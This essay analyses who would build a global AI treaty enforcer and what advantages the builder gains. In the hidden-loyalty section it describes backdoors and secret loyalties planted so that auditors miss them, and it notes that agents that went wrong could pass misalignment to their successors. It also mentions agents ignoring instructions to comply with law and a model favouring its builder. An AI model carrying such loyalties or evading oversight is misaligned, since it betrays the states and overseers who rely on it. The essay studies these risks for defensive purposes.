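# Who builds a global AI enforcer: the builder's advantage and whether joint construction removes it

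## What a global AI enforcer is and how one would be built

A global AI enforcer is an AI system assigned and equipped to detect and stop breaches of agreements between states. Nobody has built one. The idea appears in proposals for keeping the peace once AI can do most of what people do, including weapons research, espionage and war. Treaties between great powers have always lacked an authority above the signatories, so a strong state can often cheat and accept the consequences. An AI system that watched every signatory and stopped violations could solve this problem. But a company, state or group of states would have to build it, and everyone else would be subject to the system that builder had made.

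### How strong an enforcer might be

The weakest kind of enforcer only monitors. It analyses satellite images, shipping records, sensor readings and inspectors' notes, and tells the parties when one of them seems to have broken the rules. The parties then decide how to respond. Human organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency already do this job. The agency checks that states aren't turning civilian nuclear material into bombs, combining information from governments with on-site inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this as the gold standard in arms control and a possible long-run goal for a similar AI agency. Governments and companies have resisted inspection. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and when the two sides reached agreements in the early 1970s, they checked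 on each other with satellites, overflights, seismographs and spies. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

An AI monitor would also face well-funded opponents. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on fooling the verifiers. They define verification as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is keeping to the rules, typically by detecting violations, and they set penalties aside as a separate part of an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that penalties are of little use without verification. It adds that even after a scare on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis, rivals might cooperate only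 if each could check on the other.

A stronger enforcer also applies penalties, from a list that the parties agreed in advance. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, offers examples. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states could respond to forbidden development with sanctions and asset restrictions and, if nothing else worked, with narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. Governments impose all the penalties in MIRI's draft. An AI penalty agent would impose some of them instead, for instance by freezing accounts or shutting down a data centre remotely. This could deter cheating, but a state willing to bear the penalties could carry on, much as states under sanctions do now.

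The strongest enforcer could overpower any violator, including the most powerful state. It would need weapons or equally powerful cyber capabilities, and it would need to survive an attack by a state that would rather destroy it than obey it. Only an enforcer this strong could bind a great power determined to cheat. It would also be the most dangerous version, because it could use the same power against every state for bad ends.

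Some people doubt that an AI treaty would need a global enforcer. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that racing to superintelligence is bad for the racer too, so no rational state would want to build it if it had even limited trust that others were holding back. Verification could supply that trust, and force would seldom be needed. This seems right if the premise is right, but the premise is specific to superintelligence. A state that cheats on an agreement about missiles or borders may well gain from it, and in that case detecting the cheating isn't enough to stop it. Other designs have no central enforcer at all. For example, the agents described in *Treaty-Following AI* obey their own state except where an order would breach a designated treaty.

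### Why anyone would want the strongest kind

A state may attack a weaker neighbour that has sincerely agreed to limit its army, because nothing will hold the neighbour to its word once it has grown strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon (1995) listed it as one of three reasons why rational parties go to war. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) speculate briefly that AI might offer a solution. Groups that disagree about values could jointly design AI systems around a compromise, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it later.

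Most of that document is about how long such an arrangement could last. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Given AGI, it makes three claims.

The first is that people could indefinitely preserve a detailed statement of goals, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Computers can correct errors when they copy data, so mistakes don't build up, and can keep the copies in many places, so no local disaster destroys them all.

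An institution staffed by AI could pursue its goal faithfully. Human institutions drift from their goals because they delegate work to people who want other things and who eventually retire or die. AI systems might also drift, since they have to keep learning about the world, but the institution could reset them often to a tested state, have copies less exposed to new information supervise the more exposed ones, and settle disagreements between copies by majority vote. When a new kind of case came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for a ruling. For a treaty, this would be a bit like asking the people who drafted it, with their memories intact, what they meant whenever a clause was ambiguous.

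The third claim, which matters most for an enforcer, is that if most of the world's economic and military powers together founded such an institution and equipped it to defend itself, it could keep to its mandate for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, an unlimited supply of loyal AI workers and a drive to stay dominant. It wouldn't depend on anyone who might want to bring it down, so a strike or a mutiny couldn't hurt it, and it could afford to watch everyone. They estimate that, at 2022 prices, about ten dollars an hour rents eight chips that together do at least roughly as much computing as a human brain. One AI watcher for every person would eventually take up only a small share of the economy. They think stability requires much less than that, and that it might be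 enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival of similar strength or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

All of this requires that AGI exists, that most of the world's powers agree, and that somebody has solved at least an easy version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. This version is easier because human-level AI would be enough, and because a dominant institution could ban competing systems and take its time. The three consider their arguments about preserving goals and defending the institution solid, but are less sure about giving AI systems the right goals and making sure they keep them. They explicitly claim that the institution is feasible, not that it is likely, and they expect reaching agreement with other actors to be a much larger obstacle than cost.

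This durability is about as alarming as it is attractive in an enforcer. A mistake in the original mandate would last as long as the rest of it, and so would any favour the builder had secretly included for itself. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could be made to resist every change except those it was set up to accept, such as the result of a vote. A treaty's members could ask for an amendment procedure like this, but the builder would have to build that too.

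### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom says a party has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other things is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, stresses that this definition sets a high bar. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get its way. He also separates two claims that people who argue for an AI race tend to conflate. The first is that AI could in theory give a superpower this kind of advantage. The second is that a particular country can get it in practice, soon enough to justify the investment.

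The other term, "singleton", describes a condition of the world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced would qualify. A party with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to set up a singleton, but could also choose not to.

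A monitor is not a singleton, but an enforcer that can overpower any state probably is one, even if its mandate is narrow. It has the first of the two powers by definition, and Bostrom's own examples include a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice from day to day, acting as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as basic security. He thinks a good singleton could end arms races and, if created early enough, keep one state from gaining a decisive lead and using it to harm everyone else. The main danger he sees is that a bad singleton would bring down all of civilisation. When a single state goes wrong today, other states can overtake it or intervene, and its people can emigrate, but people under a bad singleton would have nowhere else to go. Bostrom also warns that creating a singleton could be harmful and risky, particularly if one nation tried to impose it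 by force on others that still had significant power.

### How a developer makes a frontier system

An enforcer able to outwit states would presumably have to be a frontier system, one about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Developers build these systems in stages, and at nearly every stage they make decisions that outsiders see poorly or not at all.

A developer begins by collecting a huge amount of text, code, images and other data, discarding what it considers useless or harmful, and deciding how much of each kind to keep. For an enforcer, it would add specialised material such as pictures of missile sites, customs records and examples of past violations. If one state supplied most of the examples, the system would probably learn to spot violations by that state's rivals much better than violations by the state itself, and this could happen without anyone intending it. Someone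 who receives only the finished model can't reconstruct a full list of the data used to train it, let alone what the developer left out.

Building an enforcer also requires compute, the chips and computing time used in training. Compute is the most visible part of the work because a large data centre is hard to hide and uses a lot of electricity, and the chips come from a small number of suppliers. But nobody can tell from outside the building what the chips are calculating.

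Training turns the data and the compute into a model. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. For a language model, the training program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next piece, compares the prediction with the actual next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand, and the weights contain no line that specifies what the model will do or for whom. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, but even the people who trained it struggle to understand it.

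At this point the model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant or an agent, so the developer shapes its behaviour with further training. People write examples of good answers. Human raters or other AI models score the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer may also set it long practice tasks with automatic grading. Through this training, the builder settles whose instructions the model follows and what it does when instructions conflict. For an enforcer, the same work would settle what counts as a breach, whose intelligence it relies on and when it stands down. A fairly small number of examples can change the model's behaviour a lot. Finnveden and colleagues remark in passing that the designer of an AGI system "should have great influence over its goals", but add that efforts to make that influence reliable have turned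 up many reasons to expect difficulty. The remark complicates their suggestion that rivals design an enforcer together, because it makes a great deal depend on who actually takes part in the design.

The builder then chooses the tests, decides when the results are good enough, and decides which results to publish. Even an honest builder can't test everything, and a system might behave well in every situation that testers can produce but badly in one they can't. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an input containing the two prime factors of a huge number, which is practically impossible for testers to generate but easy for the system to recognise. They are worried about an AI system that has gone wrong by itself, but a builder could use the same limit on testing to hide a secret trigger in the system.

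To deploy the model, an operator copies the weights onto servers, writes standing instructions, and decides which databases the system can read, which equipment it can command and who can switch it off. An enforcer's strength depends partly on which databases and equipment it is connected to. A model with access only to satellite feeds could serve as a monitor, and the same weights could serve as a penalty agent once someone connects them to the banking system.

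The treaty's members could write the enforcer's standing instructions themselves, but the evidence so far suggests that this would give them limited control. EU law puts much of the responsibility for compliance on whoever deploys an AI system, and *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports a test of whether a conscientious deployer can meet that responsibility. The researchers told AI agents which jurisdiction they were in, instructed them to follow EU law and the provider's usage policy, gave them the relevant statutory text, and described what a breach would look like, including the patterns of the test scenarios themselves. The agents still did not comply. The deployers in the test had only written instructions, and separate filters and human reviewers might do better. Still, a group of states that received a finished enforcer and wrote its rulebook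 would have much less control over it than the people who trained it.

Finally, the developer updates the system to fix faults, reflect changes in the treaty, and respond to better AI in the states being monitored. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by prohibiting anything better. To avoid falling behind, an enforcer therefore needs new weights from time to time, and the builder has to repeat the data, training and testing stages for each new version. Members can learn rather little about the fifth version by inspecting the first.

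Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, described a domestic version of the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If you are deciding how to regulate OpenAI, and ChatGPT recommends a rule that suits OpenAI very well, you may wonder whether to trust it. He also thinks AI could turn out to be more transparent than people, so that parties could verify to one another how a system works. If he is right, rivals might one day have better grounds for trusting a machine than they have ever had for trusting each other's officials. Until then, building the enforcer gives the builder some power over everyone else, which is called the builder's advantage. The builder gains this power through six channels, and closing one may leave the others open. If the system is only a monitor, the other states risk biased reports and leaked secrets, but if it is an enforcer that can defeat them all, they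 risk their independence.

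## What the builder gains that others do not

A country that builds the enforcer and hands it to a treaty organisation on the promised date can still have an advantage through six channels. It keeps its engineers, its chips and several closely related models. It may have given the system a hidden loyalty, meaning a disposition, unknown to the other members, to favour one party. It has probably shaped how the system interprets the treaty. It may go on running the data centres, holding the keys and supplying the updates, and it may be able to see what the system learns about everyone else. For some time before the handover, it was also the only country that had the system.

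### Know-how, spare compute and sister models

A project like this produces many models, because developers save copies along the way, including the general model from before they specialised it. The builder can train that general model for other purposes at a small part of the original cost, producing sister models of the enforcer. The builder also keeps any chips it doesn't hand over, and a staff who know which approaches work.

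The builder's advantage is harder to tolerate with an enforcer than with most technologies, such as a weather model, because an enforcer needs the same abilities as someone planning a surprise attack. To find a hidden data centre, it may have to trace chip shipments, pick out a suspicious building from satellite images, and break into defended computer networks. To stop a violator, it has to disable the violator's machines. A sister model would have most of these abilities without the enforcer's restrictions on when to use them.

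Current models already have some of these abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building and securing the network and deliberately left no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of about 15 hours and $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

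The test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended state. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A builder can do the same with its own models, so the results are a better guide to what a builder could do than to what an ordinary customer could do.

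The builder could also use leftover models to make better ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI companies expect an early advantage to compound into a lasting lead once models help build their successors. Some of that lead may not come from building the enforcer, since a country chosen to build it would probably be ahead already. But a global project would presumably add to the lead by bringing in other countries' money, chips and data.

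To close this channel, the builder would have to delete or hand over every saved copy and sister model, and give up the spare chips or let others monitor them. Other states would need to confirm that no copies remained, which is hard because the weights fit on a few disks. Nobody can delete what the engineers know. The builder could teach it to the other members, but then every member would know how to build an attacker. The members can probably narrow this channel a lot but not close it.

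### Hidden loyalty

Researchers usually call this a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as a case in which someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a specific actor's interests without telling the model's operators, auditors or users. The actor, known as the principal, could be a state, a company or a single executive.

Secret loyalties vary in when they operate and what they make the model do. A narrow one might make an enforcer ignore a data centre whenever a certain phrase appears in the shipping records. A broad one might make it consider, in every case, how each possible ruling would affect the builder, and decide doubtful cases in the builder's favour. The broad loyalty would be far more useful to the builder and harder to prove, since each ruling might look defensible by itself.

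*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises work in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave models narrow loyalties in the laboratory. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights, to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access, who could question the models but not look inside them, couldn't tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. It is still unclear whether anyone can build broad loyalties with current methods.

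Outsiders can attempt this too. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists hostile states and disloyal employees among those who might tamper with a model, and ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks to carry out. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has argued in a paper summarised in its newsletter, *The Pope’s Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use*, that many adversaries will try to turn AI systems against their developers and users, and that this could deter hasty deployment. So a builder also has reason to worry about tampering by its rivals. Still, the builder has by far the best access, since it runs every stage of development. If it also supplies a second AI system to monitor the enforcer, it can compromise both. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor, a hidden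 trigger that changes a system's behaviour, into a classifier designed to block harmful requests.

A secret loyalty might also outlast the model that first had it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that misaligned AI agents doing AI research could influence training so that their successors are misaligned too. An agent secretly loyal to its builder could pass on that loyalty in the same way, so the builder would need to insert it only once.

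Other states could close this channel only if they could detect a loyalty without knowing what triggers it, or monitor all of training closely enough to rule one out. Nobody can do either with much confidence today.

### The builder may be a few people

The builder discussed so far is a country, but a hidden loyalty could serve a much smaller group. People who seize power have usually needed many helpers, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running, and those helpers have sometimes refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the nonprofit Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the helpers' jobs.

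Their report describes three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace human staff with AI systems openly loyal to him or her. Somebody could put secret loyalties into AI systems that an army or a government later adopts. Or a small group could get exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. An enforcer project is unusually exposed to all three dangers because its product is a machine for coercing states. Someone who captures the strongest kind of enforcer might not need the obedience of an army, which a general who captures an ordinary ministry still needs.

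The number of people needed to plant a loyalty in an AI is already falling. Pistillo and colleagues report that by August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and that AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Across the leading companies, people reviewed less than 0.01% of what such agents did internally. The report is mainly about AI agents that go wrong by themselves, but its figures also suggest that an executive who told agents to plant a loyalty would need few human accomplices, and that few people would be in a position to notice. *AI Integrity* warns that a sudden leap in capabilities could expose executives to unprecedented temptation to do this.

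A plotter at one of these companies still faces some obstacles. Senior people, not AI agents, make the most important decisions, so the plotter might have to get past several colleagues. The agents might also refuse or leave records. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards too, including audits for secret loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several parties so that no small group has sole access to them.

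A government signing a treaty may therefore sincerely promise to hand over an impartial enforcer and be mistaken about its impartiality. The government could also be one of the victims. A parliament that distrusts its president, or a president who distrusts a laboratory, has much the same reason to want outside checks as a foreign rival does, so the builder's country has a selfish reason to accept some of them.

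### The choice of rules and how the system reads them

The people who train the enforcer are the first to decide how the treaty applies to unclear cases. For example, a treaty might ban training any model with more than a certain amount of compute, and a state might then train ten smaller models and merge them into one. The trainers will decide whether that breaks the treaty, perhaps without noticing, when they choose which examples to label as breaches. If their own country's laboratories merge models all the time, they may well label it as normal practice. The enforcer could then apply that reading to thousands of cases before any court or committee looked at one.

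Builders already set rules that their customers dislike. Anthropic's usage policies prohibit using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes the resulting dispute with the Pentagon, which dismissed the restrictions as red herrings. The restrictions may be wise, but a company chose them and applied them to a customer that commands the most powerful armed forces in the world. Anthropic also published its rules, whereas an interpretation of a rule that a system learns in training may not be written down anywhere.

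*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) suggests one way to stop a single country from making this choice. It proposes an international AI project in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes and win most decisions. But decisions about "alignment targets", the fundamental parts of the document describing how the model should behave, would need both a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

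A vote like this settles only what the document says, and AI agents have ignored even clear written rules in tests. The members would also have to agree on a large set of decided cases, check that the builder trained the system on them, and have someone other than the builder rule on new ones. This would be laborious, but this channel may still be the easiest to narrow, because all members can read the rulebook and test the system on their own cases.

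### Custody of data centres, keys and updates

Whoever runs the machines can switch the enforcer off, change its instructions or cut off its information. Whoever holds the cryptographic keys can unlock the weights and copy them. Whoever supplies the updates can replace the system that the members inspected with one they haven't. The state that hosts the data centres can send soldiers to seize them, even if the treaty forbids it.

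The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about how much control the company keeps over a model the Pentagon uses. In a court filing reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government argued that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter its model's behaviour before or during a war if it felt that its red lines were being crossed. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" for a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not see how the Pentagon was using it. Axios reports that the company also said the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. Both sides could be right. Anthropic's reply covers a copy the Pentagon already has, but the company could still change a model before delivering it, and any customer that wants the most advanced models needs new ones every few months.

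A customer can mostly close this channel by running its own copy on its own machines, with no connection to the builder, and testing every update. This works for a single customer such as the Pentagon, but not for the members of a treaty. A copy that can overpower any state is a weapon, and giving one to every member would defeat the purpose, so the members have to share custody of a single system.

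Forethought proposes placing half of its project's data centres in the United States, while giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. It would also split the encrypted weights among the founders, so that unlocking the weights would require two-thirds of them to agree. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once they contain a very powerful system. But if that system is an enforcer, a member about to be punished for cheating could use a kill switch to turn it off. To solve both problems fully, the members would need an arrangement in which no member could run, change or stop the system alone, and in which a host that seized the data centres would get nothing it could use.

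### The secrets the enforcer collects

Even to confirm that a country is obeying the treaty, an enforcer may have to learn what that country most wants to hide, such as where it keeps its missiles, what its companies are doing with their chips and which of its networks are badly protected. After a few years, the enforcer could hold the best collection of military and commercial secrets in the world. A builder that could read its logs would know where each of its rivals was weak.

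This has happened with human inspectors. In the 1990s the United Nations sent teams to Iraq to find and destroy banned weapons. The journalist Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post in 1999 that American intelligence services had used those teams to plant equipment and eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the knowledge of the UN agency in charge. The United States could do this without corrupting the inspections themselves because it had supplied people and equipment for them.

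The builder of an AI system might not need to plant anything in it to learn the secrets it sees. If the builder trains the next version of the enforcer on what the current version has seen, some of those secrets may end up in the weights, because models memorise parts of their training data. The builder could also reasonably ask for records of the system's mistakes in order to fix them, and investigating a false alarm about a secret base requires information about the base.

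Closing this channel would require sealed equipment that processes the raw information and releases only the kinds of answer the parties have agreed on, such as whether a site has broken a limit. The builder would then have to repair faults using invented cases or cases the state concerned had agreed to release. The repairs would probably be slower and worse, but the other members would no longer have to rely on the builder's discretion.

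### The interval before handover

Custody arrangements may start too late, however good they are, because there will be a period when only the builder has a working enforcer.

A company that trains a new model also has it before its customers and competitors do. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it later that month. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, which by its definition includes models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. So for at least several days, OpenAI had a model with this rating that its customers and competitors lacked. There is no sign that OpenAI misused it, and other companies had strong models of their own. But in the same number of days, the sole owner of a much stronger system might be able to steal its rivals'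 plans, leave backdoors in their networks and start training a successor. It could then still hand over the enforcer on schedule, with every seal intact.

The interval also has no clear beginning. A model's abilities grow during training, and a half-finished enforcer might be usable for attacks well before it can reliably judge treaty breaches. The end is just as unclear if the builder decides when testing is complete, because the builder can always find a reason to test for another month.

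AISI's work suggests a partial remedy. OpenAI let a government body examine the model before the launch, so at least one outsider knew what it could do. Testers from rival states could do the same for an enforcer. They could warn everyone that the system had become dangerous, but they couldn't stop the builder from using it. Preventing that would require that the builder never be able to run any version of the model alone, even an unfinished one, and that the members jointly control the machines from the first day of training.

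### What the builder intends and what it merely has

Of the six channels, only hidden loyalty requires someone to do something wrong on purpose. A builder with no bad intentions would still gain know-how and sister models, have the system first, and could easily end up with the keys and the secrets as well. It might also bias the system without knowing it.

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how an AI might come to favour its builder. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, had pointed to examples of the model searching for Musk's views before giving its own on politics, including the Israel/Palestine conflict. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, since nobody had deliberately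 created it. But it would make little difference to a state that lost a ruling whether the enforcer favoured its builder by design or by accident.

Intentions are also hard to establish, even for courts. In August 2026 a judge in California found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company by labelling it a supply chain risk (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The cases involved different rules, so the rulings don't directly contradict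 each other. But the appeals court based its conclusion on what Anthropic might do, and such a fear can be reasonable even if the company never planned to do it.

If American courts can't easily settle such a question about an American company, rival governments will have more trouble judging a foreign military project. A correct judgment could also go out of date, because the next president or chief executive would inherit control of the enforcer. So rivals have to respond to what the builder could do as well as to what it seems to want.

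The choice of remedy still depends on the builder's intentions. A builder that has an advantage but doesn't want it may be glad to give it up so that others accept the enforcer, and might delete the sister models and welcome joint custody. One that wants the advantage will give up only what inspectors can see. Rivals can therefore learn a little from what a builder refuses to do, but only a little, because an honest builder may also refuse to open its data centres for fear that someone will steal the weights.

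## Whether the advantage would be decisive, and what rivals do first

How rivals respond to the builder depends largely on how big a lead they think the enforcer will give it. If the lead only makes the builder richer and better armed, other states can still bargain, retaliate and catch up. If it amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, they can't do any of this once the system works, so they have to act before then. An enforcer project might put its builder some months ahead, and researchers disagree about whether a lead of that size could be decisive.

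### How a few months could be enough

Followers usually catch up in technology because copying is cheaper than inventing. AI could be an exception, because AI systems can do AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. If this made research ten times as fast, as they suppose, a developer who started six months before anyone else would be five years of progress ahead, measured at the old pace, when the second developer began.

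Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, report that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. These companies have a commercial interest in making such claims, but a defence ministry can't plan on the assumption that they are wrong.

Outsiders find it hard to tell how close a recursion is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that it might be doubling the pace of progress, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid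 helping other developers. Even the people who saw all the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, but a rival government would see much less. The builder of an enforcer would also have the same legitimate reason to hide the facts its rivals most want to know.

A state that pulled far ahead could turn its lead into weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they worry more about a state that can keep producing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone can respond than about any one of these. Such a state might eventually be able to destroy or block its rivals' nuclear forces.

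### A six-month lead in METR's units

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, can quantify a lead of this kind. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Six months is about 1.67 doublings, so a developer with a six-month lead has a time horizon about 3.2 times (2^1.67) as long as its rival's. The best public models now reach about 27 hours, so a rival six months behind would be at about eight and a half hours.

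The ratio describes the trend fairly reliably. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of up to 10% would keep the ratio, now 3.2, between 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

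How much a 3.2-fold difference matters is harder to judge. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks taking them thirty. A model can therefore make the tenfold increase from three minutes to thirty quite easily, but the tenfold increase from thirty minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement.

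Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. But Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year ago were clearly below it.

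Even a perfect measure of software ability wouldn't measure military power. Suppose that breaking into a rival's missile command network takes a skilled person 20 hours. The leader's model, with its 27-hour horizon, would probably succeed more often than not, and the follower's would usually fail. If the job takes four hours, both can probably do it, and if it takes a thousand, neither can. The same 3.2-fold lead might therefore decide a war or make no difference, depending on how long the rival's defences take to break. The lead also doesn't account for how many copies of the model each side can run, or how many missiles, ships and factories it has.

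### Industry, deterrence and imitation

An AI system might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test the design, build factories and manufacture thousands of interceptors. AI could speed up much of this, and robots could eventually do the physical work. But ordering machine tools and pouring concrete take time, so a six-month lead could easily run out before the first factory opened.

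Nuclear weapons also make domination much harder, because they let a country deter a far stronger opponent. As Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city doing so. An attacker would therefore need to stop almost every warhead. If a rival had 300 warheads and a new defence stopped 95% of them, 15 would still get through. The attacker would also have to trust a defence that nobody had ever used in a nuclear war.

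Rivals can also catch up by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers, studying its products and stealing its model weights. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that one state could get a decisive lead, note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that gradual gains in AI would probably spread across borders, so a state could stay competitive without being at the frontier. They conclude that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it both produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrence.

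The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and would have had to deliver them by bomber. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet Union catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive strike on the Soviet Union, but the American government didn't launch one.

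The American atomic monopoly shows that having a terrible weapon first doesn't by itself bring domination. But it is an imperfect guide to AI, because an AI system could design its successor or break into an enemy's command network, which an atomic bomb can't do. The United States also chose restraint, and another government might not.

Mateusz's more extreme example is the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age technology and have driven off everyone who tried to make contact. Modern states are vastly more powerful, yet no one has been able to impose their will on the islanders without doing more harm than they would accept. A ruthless state with a strong motive could conquer the island, so the example mainly shows that domination also depends on how much harm the stronger side is willing to do.

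At the current pace of progress, a six-month lead looks too small to let anyone dominate a nuclear power. The argument that it could be decisive depends on recursive self-improvement, cyberattacks that need no factories, or both. Nobody knows how fast recursive self-improvement would go or where it would stop. Mateusz also warns that a failed bid for domination could leave two heavily armed blocs in a standoff like the Cold War, with AI making any war between them more destructive.

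An enforcer could give its builder a decisive advantage with a smaller technical lead than a rival's ordinary AI project would need, because the treaty might remove the other members' protections. Those members might reduce their nuclear forces because the enforcer guarantees their safety. They might stop developing frontier AI because the treaty forbids it, which would keep them from building a similar system. They might also connect the enforcer to their data centres and banks, so a builder with secret control wouldn't need to break in.

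### Why the builder can't simply promise restraint

The builder could try to reassure everyone by promising never to misuse the system. But such a promise is subject to the commitment problem, which Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* made central to the study of why states fight.

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this with an imaginary Strongland that has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If they divide the disputed goods roughly 80 to 20, each gets about what it could expect from fighting, without the cost. Fearon asks why rational states sometimes fight anyway. Besides the commitment problem, he points to private information about strength and resolve, which each state has a motive to misrepresent. (He finds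 a third reason, disputes over things that can't be divided, less convincing.)

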